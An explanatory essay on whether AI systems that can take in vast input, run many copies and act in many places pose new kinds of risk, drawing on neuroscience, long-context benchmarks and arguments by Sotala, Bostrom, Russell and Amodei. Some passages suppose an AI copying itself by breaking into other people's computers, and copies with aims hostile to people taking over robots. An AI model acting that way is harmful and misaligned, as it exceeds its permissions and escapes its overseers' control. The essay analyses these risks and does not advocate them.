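# Does a machine with unlimited input and no human limits on attention and location pose qualitatively new risks?

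## Human limits on input, attention and place, and what a new kind of risk would be

A person takes in information slowly, attends to one demanding task at a time and can be in only one place. Unlike a person, an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be copied, so whoever runs it can divide a very large body of input among many copies, have them attend to many things at once and connect each to a different place. Writers disagree about whether these capacities create a new kind of risk or only enlarge risks that governments, companies and criminals already pose. Some hold that such a machine differs in kind from any human. Others see a difference of degree that becomes dangerous past a certain point. Sceptics answer that large organisations have long had the same capacities, or that the real danger lies elsewhere.

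Suppose a company wants to know what its customers are complaining about, and asks one employee to follow a hundred hour-long telephone calls that all take place at the same time. The employee can follow only one. Listening to recordings of them all would take a hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 160 words a minute as a comfortable pace for a listener, so transcripts of the calls would contain about 960,000 words. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), so reading the transcripts would take about 67 hours. A company with an AI system can instead assign each call to a separate copy of the system and have notes on all of them when the callers hang up.

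It could also hire a hundred people. They would finish just as soon, but each would know about only one call and would have to learn about the others from their colleagues. As Xie and Alanwar point out, two brains share no memory, and anything that passes between them has to leave through one person's body and enter through another's senses. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages that researchers have measured. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The hundred AI copies have a version of the same problem, since each has processed only one call.

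### One demanding task at a time

Psychologists usually show that people queue their tasks by giving a volunteer two quick tasks, each with its own signal and response, and varying the gap between the signals. When the gap is long, the volunteer does both tasks at normal speed, but when it is short, only the second response is late. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, appears even when the two tasks use different senses and different muscles, and even when volunteers could earn money by working on both at once, so it does not seem to be a habit that people could drop if they tried.

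*Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* (Yue, Newton and Marois, 2025) describes a search for the queue in the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, usually too slowly to separate two tasks a fraction of a second apart. The researchers used a high-field scanner that took an image every 199 milliseconds, about ten times as fast as standard methods. In one task, the 26 volunteers heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching position. In the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed the matching button. Each task took about a second on its own. When the second signal came 1,500 milliseconds after the first, the second response took 1,072 milliseconds. When the gap was only 300 milliseconds, the second response took 1,607 milliseconds, over half a second longer,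 while the first task slowed by just 32 milliseconds.

To find out where the delay arose, the researchers trained a pattern-recognition program on scans of people doing one task alone, so that it could identify from brain activity which of the eight sounds or colours was presented. Then they ran the program on scans from overlapping tasks. In the auditory cortex, which handles sound, the pattern came no later than usual. The delay appeared in the multiple-demand network, a set of areas at the front and side of the brain that become active in almost any effortful task. There the first task kept its normal timing and the second peaked 697 milliseconds late. Hearing therefore continued in parallel, but choosing a response did not. The evidence for parallel sensing comes only from hearing, because eye movements in the sound task also activated the visual cortex and spoiled the comparison there.

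A half-second delay matters little with two button presses, because the queue clears almost at once. But a live conversation delivers two or three new words every second, and a hundred conversations deliver more than 250, so a listener who tried to follow them all would never catch up. The listener couldn't hold the backlog in mind either. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human limits as a guide for machine design, cites Miller's classic estimate that working memory holds about seven items, give or take two.

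### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to put a single number on how much information a person can act on. Their method is to ask how many different actions a person might take in a given time, and to count only the differences that matter for the task. Take a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

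2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

One might blame the fingers. So the authors also looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so taking in one of them means taking in 65 bits. A record holder did that in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with no need for fast fingers while looking. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities:

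| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These figures vary by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is a rough estimate. Other methods give even lower estimates. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how unpredictable a series of images was and how briefly each one appeared. They estimated from people's errors that cognitive control (the selecting and ranking of what reaches the conscious mind) has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second.

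The senses gather information far faster than a person acts on it. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million of them, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister therefore put the ratio between what the senses gather and what a person acts on at about 100 million to one. The gap is smaller when measured after the retina, which compresses the signal before it reaches the brain. Xie and Alanwar report one estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the eye's output, which would still leave a gap of a million to one. At 10 bits per second, someone who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years.

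Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected in a 2025 Comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but deny that it holds for movements people control without thinking. They say that controlling these movements occupies most neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times in 2024 that the estimate leaves out the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

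Much of this disagreement is over what to count. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) returns to the Rubik's cube, where the decision to turn a face counts towards the 10 bits. The grip, finger positions and small corrections by touch do not, although the nervous system has to manage all of them. Following a conversation is much more like deciding which face to turn, so the objection doesn't change the limit that matters for the hundred calls. People can walk while they listen, but they still can't listen to two callers at once.

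Zheng and Meister consider whether people absorb a great deal of information without noticing it. They cite a classic experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual system adapted to lines within a range of about 40 degrees of orientation, instead of the full 180 found in normal surroundings. Even if the adaptation was perfect, the kittens learned only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits. One example cannot rule out every way of absorbing information unnoticed, but Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly proposed one that carries a large amount.

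### Why one place, and why one thing

Nobody knows why the brain works this way. It has plenty of neurons for doing more. Zheng and Meister note that the human prefrontal cortex contains enough to run 5,000 fruit flies. Yet people at a noisy party follow only one conversation at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would give a player a huge advantage.

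One explanation that Zheng and Meister discuss is that human thought may be restricted to a single path because it reuses machinery from early nervous systems, which steered small animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in one place, can sense only what is there and has to choose one movement, so it gains nothing from working out several paths from several positions at once. This would explain how the limit arose, but not which part of the brain imposes it. Meister told Scientific American that the inability to run, say, 1,000 thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about".

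### Weights, instances, context windows and agents

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. A company has to find or train a second good interpreter, but to run a second copy of a model it needs only another computer.

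An instance is one running copy of a model. Each instance has its own input and task, so the hundred telephone calls need one set of weights and a hundred instances. An instance's context window is the amount of text or other input it can work with at one time. If a call is too long for the window, someone has to cut it up or shorten it first. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a computer. For example, an instance is an agent if it turns a call into a page of notes, then looks up the customer's order, books a repair and checks the next day whether the engineer came, but it is hardly an agent if it only writes the notes.

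A machine that runs many instances of an agent can also, in a sense, be in many places. The computers themselves are in particular buildings, but each instance can act wherever it has a connection, such as a telephone line, a company's accounts or a camera above a street, and a hundred instances can have a hundred different connections.

"Unlimited" is an idealisation. Context windows are finite, and the number of instances depends on chips, electricity and money, so how much machines can take in and run in parallel has to be measured. An operator can loosen most of these limits by buying more hardware, but money has not yet stopped a human brain from queuing tasks. Dividing work among instances can also separate related information. If two customers describe different halves of the same fault on separate calls, no instance will connect them unless the notes from both calls reach one context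 window with the relevant details intact.

### Four tests for a new kind of risk

It is easy to argue about whether a risk is "qualitatively new" without ever settling what would count as an answer. A workable definition is that a new kind of risk meets at least one of four tests:

1. It involves a way of causing harm that no person or organisation has had before.
2. It involves a threshold effect that removes an existing safeguard.
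3. It changes the distribution of outcomes, so that disasters become likelier even if average harm does not rise.
4. It overwhelms an existing defence that people cannot repair by doing more of it.

A risk that meets none of these criteria is a familiar risk that has become larger, and it may be enormous.

The first test is strict because it compares the machine with organisations as well as individuals. A system that listens to a hundred calls at once does something no person can do, but it fails the test because a call centre with a hundred staff can do the same. To pass, the machine would have to do something that no number of employees could do, however well paid and organised they were.

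A threshold effect is a change in outcome that appears only once some quantity passes a certain point. Zheng and Meister briefly mention a snail crossing a highway, which shows how a difference of degree can meet the second test. Snails sense and respond slowly, which is good enough among other slow things. If the approaching danger speeds up little by little, the snail still has time to react at first. Past a certain speed, the danger arrives before the snail can respond, and its reactions no longer protect it, so a change only in degree has removed a safeguard that used to work. (Zheng and Meister expect people to end up in the snail's position on roads that engineers have rebuilt for self-driving vehicles.) The safeguard at stake for people may be as ordinary as the cost of having someone watched.

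The changes that matter for the third test don't show up in averages. If a hundred clerks each have a 1 in 100 chance per day of making a mistake that costs $1 million, the average loss is $1 million a day. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all hundred make one on the same day is 1 in 10<sup>200</sup>. If a hundred instances with a shared flaw replace the clerks, and the flaw causes all of them to make the mistake on one day in a hundred, the average loss is still $1 million a day. But the losses now come $100 million at a time, three or four times a year, and a company that could absorb the clerks' mistakes may not survive the first of them.

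Many defences grow with the threat. If twice as many forged cheques come in, a bank can put twice as many people on checking signatures. Human approval of what AI agents do may be harder to scale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a stream of approval requests tires reviewers until they approve by reflex, in which case sending them more requests weakens the check. A company might hire more reviewers, or it might give up on checking every action. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats a supervisor's attention as a scarce resource, which calls for deciding which agents deserve scrutiny and when an agent must stop and ask. Hiring would be more of the same defence, so if it restores the protection at a bearable cost, the fourth test is not met. The test is met if only a different way of supervising would restore it.

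Even people who agree on all the facts may disagree about what counts as a new "kind" of risk, partly because they compare the machine with different things. The system that follows a hundred calls looks new compared with one employee, but compared with a call centre it looks like a way to save on wages. People also differ over which changes matter. Someone who counts only new ways of doing harm will care about the first test and regard the other three as matters of scale, while an official who has to decide whether existing rules will still work will find the second and fourth more useful. The snail example can be argued either way too. Heavy things have always crushed snails, so the highway is not new in that sense, but it is new if the question is whether a snail's reactions can still save it.

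## How much current AI systems can take in, attend to and do in parallel

In late 2026 the leading AI models can take in up to about a million tokens at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and English text averages about 1.33 tokens per word, according to *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts 922,000 tokens of input and can write up to 128,000 tokens of output, according to the company's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*. That input limit is enough for both *War and Peace*, which would take a person about 40 hours to read, and *The Great Gatsby*. Transcripts of the hundred telephone calls total 960,000 words, or nearly 1.3 million tokens, so a single instance could take in only about 72 of the calls.

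### What attention means in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the central calculation in a transformer is confusingly called "attention". In the sentence "The boiler that the engineer repaired on Monday has stopped again", a model has to connect "stopped" with "boiler", eight words earlier, to make sense of it. For every token, the model computes a query (roughly, what kind of information would help here), a key (what kind of information this token contains) and a value (the information itself). It scores the query for "stopped" against the key of each token so far, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. It mixes the values in those proportions, so "boiler" might contribute a lot and "Monday" very little. A large model does this in dozens of layers, with several sets of queries in each.

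Human attention leaves things out, whereas a transformer with full attention gives every earlier token some weight, however small. The chips can process thousands of input tokens simultaneously, so nothing in the context window has to wait the way the second task did in the brain-scanning experiment. However, an instance normally produces its output one token at a time.

The drawback is the number of comparisons. Each token pairs with all those before it, so an input of *n* tokens makes about *n*²/2 pairs. For a million tokens:

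1,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 2 = 500 billion pairs

An input 100 times longer has 10,000 times as many pairs of tokens, or 5 quadrillion, and every layer with full attention must process them all.

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists several techniques that have made long windows practical. FlashAttention arranges the comparisons between tokens so that chips spend less time moving numbers in and out of memory. Ring attention spreads a long input over many chips. Both still compare every pair of tokens, but sparse attention skips most pairs. In some layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, each token is compared with only the latest 1,024 tokens. Such a layer makes about 260 million comparisons on an input of 256,000 tokens, where full attention would make 33 billion. But it cannot directly connect the end of a book with the beginning, so Google alternates these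 layers with others that use full attention.

Linear attention replaces the comparisons between tokens with a running summary of fixed size, which the model updates at each token. Doubling the input then doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it, but the summary inevitably loses detail as the text grows. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. This saves a lot of computation, but in the full-attention layers an input 100 times longer still needs 10,000 times as many comparisons.

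### Accuracy on long inputs

A model can use a text poorly even when the text fits in its context window. How much accuracy falls as the text gets longer depends mostly on the task.

Finding a passage is now nearly a solved problem. In one common test, a model receives a long conversation full of requests for poems and essays, eight of them almost identical, and has to reproduce the answer to a particular one of those eight. OpenAI's launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for that test. In another test, GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of links in a network and has to find the points that lie a given number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia, a secondary source, reports scores for Mythos 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. *CorpusQA* (2026) describes a harder test, in which answering a question requires calculations across a whole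 collection of documents, but the models tested date from 2025.

| Model | Task | Score on shorter input | Score on longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Find one of eight similar passages | 100 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Find one of eight similar passages | 91.5 (256,000–512,000) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
| Mythos 5 | Trace a route through a network | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
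| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Calculate across many documents | 80.2 (128,000) | 50.7 (1 million) |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's leading model, so a weakness at full input length can mostly disappear from one model to the next. Performance on the network test also depends heavily on the task. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to name the points that link directly to a given one, 18 points more than when it had to trace a route.

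Small models show the same split at much shorter lengths. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B retrieved a fact perfectly from 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy was about 30% at only 16,000 tokens when it had to follow a variable through six changes. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points across 26 older, openly available models as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, largely because many of them made up more answers about things that did not appear in the documents.

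Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, found the sharpest drop in accuracy using a search task. They gave models about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked for the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, found them 97% of the time. When the researchers scattered eight near-misses through the list, each with one pair out of order, its success rate fell to 1%. When they put the near-misses next to the answer instead, the rate was 98%.

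A million-token window may still be useful for careful work. Jain and Velingker limited the models' output to 16,000 tokens in most tests, and reaching that limit was the main cause of failure. When real documents replaced random strings, scattered near-misses lowered Opus's score only from 61% to 49%. An agent could also write and run an ordinary program that solves the puzzle easily. Still, the result suggests that a machine may struggle to pick one significant message out of thousands that look almost like it.

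On more natural material, the effect of length is modest. Qin and colleagues gave four models 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. An increase in text length from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task was associated with a drop in score of 1.1 points when the relevant passages were close together and 2.0 points when they were far apart. The researchers call the second drop sharp, which seems an overstatement. Their more useful finding may be that the passages needed for an answer typically made up 0.66% of the text.

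### Reading selectively and dividing the reading

If less than 1% of a text matters, there is little reason to put all of it in the window. With retrieval, the operator stores the text outside the model, and either a search program or the model itself selects the parts to load. Belcak and colleagues saved long inputs as files and gave two models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary commands for searching and opening them. On seven sets of tests, with documents of up to about 2 million words, the models scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when they received the full input. They processed roughly the same amount of text per question however long the documents were, so in this sense an AI system can already take in far more than its window holds.

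Long tasks create a similar problem, because an agent's own record of its work can fill the window. Usually the model then summarises the record and continues from the summary, losing detail each time. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin repeatedly and later has to report a particular toss, which the summary will eventually omit. Their solution is to keep the full record in storage, where the agent can look things up. OpenAI has built something like this for GPT-6 Astra, which can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

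Search works well when the question suggests where to look. It doesn't help much if a company wants to know how many of its hundred callers sounded angry, since an angry caller may never use the word "angry". A person or an AI instance has to go through every call, so the solution is to divide the reading. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a small model that splits a document among agents, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On a test of classifying many items and then answering questions about the totals, the small model did worse than the much stronger GPT-5.4 on short documents but matched it on those over 40,000 tokens, even though GPT-5.4 received the whole document at once.

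Dividing the input among instances also reduces the number of comparisons that attention requires. One instance with an input of 100 million tokens would have to make 5 quadrillion comparisons per layer. A hundred instances with a million tokens each make 50 trillion in total, a hundredth as many. The other 99% are never made because no instance compares a token in one piece with a token in another, which is why the system can fail to connect the two customers' halves of one fault. The small model had a version of this problem when it had to find the most common words in a long text. The way it combined the agents' findings lost information, since a word can be the most common overall without making the shortlist for any piece, and its results got worse as the text grew.

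### How one model serves many users

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and for a single user the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore process many requests together. The chip fetches a portion of the weights once, uses it for every request in the batch, and moves on to the next portion. Each request keeps its own context, so nothing a customer types in one conversation appears in another. An instance in this sense is mostly a context and a place in the batch, so the company doesn't need a new machine for each one.

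Each instance needs its own memory. The server caches the keys and values of all the tokens so far to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the context. The more each instance has taken in, the fewer instances fit on the same chips.

Belcak and colleagues measured the trade-off on Nvidia H100 chips by sending each model more and more simultaneous requests until total output stopped rising. With contexts of up to 16,000 tokens instead of 256,000, the same hardware produced 3.6 times as many tokens per second for GLM 5.2 and 7 times as many for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Someone with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between running a few instances that each take in a lot and many that each take in a little. Better memory management makes this trade-off less severe. In grouped-query attention, for instance, several sets of queries share one set of keys and values, which shrinks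 the cache.

Instances serving a million different users don't need to coordinate, because the requests are unrelated. To put many instances on one job, someone has to divide it. Often another instance, the lead agent, now does this and writes instructions for each part. Each subagent starts with only its instructions in context, does the work with its own tools and returns a short report. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that, in the company's own tests, could coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". The lead agent's context window is also finite. A thousand reports of 1,000 tokens each would fill a million-token window, so a much larger team needs intermediate lead agents of some kind, or a way to filter what reaches the main one.

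### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The best-documented example of this scale is mathematical. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents proved in September 2026 that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

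On 1 September, OpenAI's staff set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, and on some easier problems. They divided the agents into groups. Agents could message others in their group, run code and consult a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that asked them to prove that flows stay smooth, and others received versions that asked them to disprove it. Meanwhile, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point.

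Copies do not automatically share what they learn, so the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. The group that found the answer ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify took another 17 hours.

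Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The true total is probably lower, because some of the agents joined late. Agent-hours are also hard to compare with human hours. OpenAI says the agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, which is roughly 148,000 tokens, or 111,000 words, per agent-hour. A typist at 120 words a minute produces 7,200 words in an hour. But thousands of agents working on the same question must have repeated one another's work and tried the same failed approaches, and nobody knows how many hours of a good mathematician's time the whole run was equivalent to.

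The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour, so most of their output was working that they never sent to another agent. Their total output would fill about 130,000 context windows of a million tokens each, so no instance could have taken in everything the others had done, even with a window many times larger.

More agents would not necessarily have finished sooner. Some steps depend on earlier ones, and those have to happen in order. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument that leads to a simple formula: if a share *s* of a job has to happen in order and the rest can be divided among *N* workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

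1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

If a tenth of a job has to be done in order, 10,000 workers finish it just under ten times as fast as one, and a million would be barely faster. Listening to a hundred separate calls involves almost no work that has to be done in order, so it is an ideal job for a machine that can attend to many inputs at once. Proving a theorem involves more, although groups can try different routes at the same time.

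### Being in many places

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, so the same model can run in several companies' data centres. That lets a service continue when one site loses power, and shortens delays by putting the computers closer to users. Customers who care which country their data goes to can pay Anthropic 10% more to process their requests only in the United States. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are public. Belcak and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 on sixteen H100 chips, which would cost about $62 an hour to rent at their price of $3.85 per chip per hour. They also ran smaller models on a single desktop machine.

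An AI instance running in Virginia can update a customer's record in Paris as easily as one nearby. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, manage a calendar, and install and test software. It scored 72.6% on a test of realistic computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. But a company can start a hundred such tasks at once, in a hundred different systems, if it has a login for each.

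Physical places are harder to reach. An instance can watch a street only if somebody has put up a camera, and it can move a box only if there is a robot or a person to lift it. It can book a hundred repairs in a minute, but an engineer still has to drive to each house in turn. Models are getting better at controlling robots. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But running more instances doesn't add robots, so working in a thousand kitchens at once would still take a thousand of them.

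### What remains scarce

Computing power is scarce even for the companies with the most of it. OpenAI had to take agents off the other Millennium problems to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Users can pay Anthropic double for a mode in which Fable 5.2 works up to 2.5 times as fast, but every extra instance needs memory and processing time on a chip that could be used for other work.

Cost limits some tasks much more than others. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. If transcripts of the hundred calls already exist, it can take them all in for about $10, and writing a page of notes on each would add less than $3, not counting any reasoning along the way. Long thinking by thousands of agents is far more expensive. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math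 solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The actual cost of running the internal model is unknown, but the software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour.

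Access to data also limits what a machine can take in, and buying more chips doesn't help. It can process a conversation only if somebody recorded it, and it can read company accounts or medical records only if it has permission or breaks in. To keep their source code private, some owners store it on their own computers, where an outside model can't reach it. Much of what people know, such as why a colleague really resigned, isn't written down anywhere.

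The speed of events outside the computer also limits what agents can do. Mathematics suits large teams of agents unusually well because they need nothing from the outside world except electricity, and a program can check the result. In medicine, ten thousand agents might design a trial overnight, but they can't shorten the year it has to follow patients. Even the hundred instances on the telephone spend most of their time waiting for customers to speak, though each could process the transcript of an hour-long call in seconds.

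## The case that such a machine differs in kind from any human

When a hundred people each listen to one telephone call, they end up with a hundred separate memories. If a hundred copies of an AI system could pool what they learned, so that each knew everything the others had heard, they would be something other than a large staff. The case for a difference in kind depends mainly on this possibility. At its strongest, it goes like this:

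1. A person has one body and one train of deliberate thought, and can pass on knowledge only slowly, through words and examples.
2. An organisation consists of people, so it can grow without escaping those limits. Its members still have to tell one another what they know, and they still have interests of their own.
3. Anyone who has the weights of an AI model can make exact copies, which can take in different things and act in different places at the same time.
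4. Copies can share what they learn directly, by changing their weights, so each gains what all the others learned.
5. Copies can have the same aims, which would let them work together without the rivalry and free-riding that hold organisations back.
6. A large enough group of copies could therefore know and do things that no group of people could, whatever its size.
7. If the group's aims conflicted with people's, or if someone used it against them, it could cause harm in a way that no person or organisation has been able to.

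Conclusion: such a machine poses a new kind of risk.

Few people would dispute that humans share knowledge slowly or that software is easy to copy. The claims about pooled learning and shared aims are more controversial, and they come from different writers.

### Copying a worker

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the ways a mind running on a computer might outperform a human one. Such a mind could be an AI or an upload, which is a human mind transferred to a computer. Even a mind that thinks only 10% faster than an equal rival would gain more than a month of thinking time every year. Extra processors might not make it think faster, but they would let it follow more trains of thought at once and consider more in each decision.

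Digital minds differ from people most sharply in how easily they can be copied. A person needs two or three decades to become productive, and raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years when Sotala was writing. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware it runs on. Sotala estimated that one mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into other people's computers. The estimate assumes that a mind needs 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second, that home computers become a hundred times as powerful, and that the mind takes over no more machines than the best criminals of the time, who controlled as many as 350,000 by one count. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had about 10,000 agents at once, so 12,000 no longer seems far-fetched, although nobody knows how those agents compare with the human-level minds in Sotala's estimate.

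The copies might also cooperate better than people do. In 1965 Mancur Olson showed why large groups struggle to act together even when all their members want the same thing. If an industry would benefit from a lobbying campaign, each company is tempted to let the others pay for it. Sotala suggests that copies could share a single set of goals and have no self-interest, so that one would accept deletion as long as others survived to finish the work. Such a group would not need anyone to enforce its agreements. And if skills came in separable modules, a copy that learned a skill could pass it to all the others.

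James Bach argued in 2010 that companies, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would only give them more of the same power. Sotala replies that organisations can add people but can't make them think faster. Organisations also lose efficiency as they grow, and small groups inside them often divert them from their original goals. Hiring more people doesn't solve either problem and may well make both worse.

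It is less clear how much of this applies to current AI. Sotala says most of the advantages depend on minds being easy to modify, but today's models are much easier to copy than to modify. Copying a file requires no understanding of its contents, while giving a model a particular aim still depends on training, which works imperfectly.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of greater-than-human intelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

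The ability to attend to many things and operate in many places fits the collective form best. Running more instances adds minds without making any of them cleverer, just as a thousand people who can't follow a proof don't understand it any better as a group. The collective form also looks the most like a difference of degree, because companies and scientific communities are already collective intelligences.

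But Bostrom also thought that the members of a collective could be loosely or tightly connected, and that if their connections kept getting tighter, the collective might eventually become a single mind. If he is right, whether such a machine differs in kind from any human depends heavily on how well its copies can share what they know.

### Every book before lunch

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts with a machine that is more capable than one person. If *n* people can put an astronaut on the Moon or run a country, then *n* copies of the machine, connected in the same way, can do it too. Russell calls this a lower bound on what the copies could do, because people are badly connected. Each brain holds its own information, and the *n* people spend most of their time in meetings. A machine doesn't need to divide information this way, so it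 might notice connections that people miss because no one person has seen all the relevant information. Russell suggests that scientists may already have enough experimental evidence to devise a cure for cancer but haven't put it together.

Russell then considers how far a machine could scale up individual activities. At a book a week, a person would need 2.9 million years to read all 150 million books ever written. A machine could read them in a few hours by processing them in parallel, and more chips would make it faster. In Aventine's interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell said that a big enough data centre could finish "before lunch". The same machine could watch hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras and listen to every radio station and telephone conversation. It could also control thousands or millions of robot bodies and reach people through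 the billions of screens they already own.

A large company can now afford to have a model read the whole collection. If the average book has 100,000 words, or 133,000 tokens, the collection comes to about 20 trillion tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's public price of $8 per million input tokens, processing them once would cost about $160 million. But they would fill 20 million context windows, and an instance reading chemistry textbooks has no access to what another instance has just found in a medical journal. Russell's argument depends on a single mind that has read everything, and running more instances doesn't produce one.

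Russell also warns against imagining a machine that knows everything. To find out whether a drug cures an animal, it would have to wait several weeks or know enough biology to simulate the result, though it could run vast numbers of experiments at once. It would even be at a disadvantage in understanding people, because it would have to work them out from behaviour and books. Someone who sees a neighbour hit a thumb with a hammer knows roughly how it feels because the two have similar brains.

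### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is similarly alarmed but does not assume that copies share one mind. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an AI that he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work on its own for weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

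Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that such a country has appeared, with 50 million inhabitants, all more capable than any Nobel laureate. They think ten times as fast as humans, so in a day they would do as much thinking as 500 million geniuses at human speed. The adviser would have to ask whether the country was hostile, and whether terrorists or a dictator could use it. Even if it was peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or change the world too fast for other countries to stay stable. The inhabitants would have no bodies, but Amodei points out that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

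A powerful hostile country is a familiar kind of danger, and Amodei mentions Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. But a country of 50 million AIs would form in a much less familiar way. It could appear as soon as its weights were ready and the training computers were free, whereas a real country needs decades to raise and educate that many people. A rival might be able to run an AI country of its own, but it could not match this one by recruiting people, because the world doesn't have another 50 million of that ability.

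Amodei says the copies would work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", so presumably they would still need something like meetings. His comparison is therefore less radical than Russell's and easier to defend. It depends on the copies' number, speed and ability, so it would still hold if they turned out to be poor at sharing what they know. But it requires far more agents working on one job than OpenAI's 10,000.

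### How copies could pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton gives the most precise account of a group that is more than a staff. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, which include today's AI models. His account is easiest to follow with two copies.

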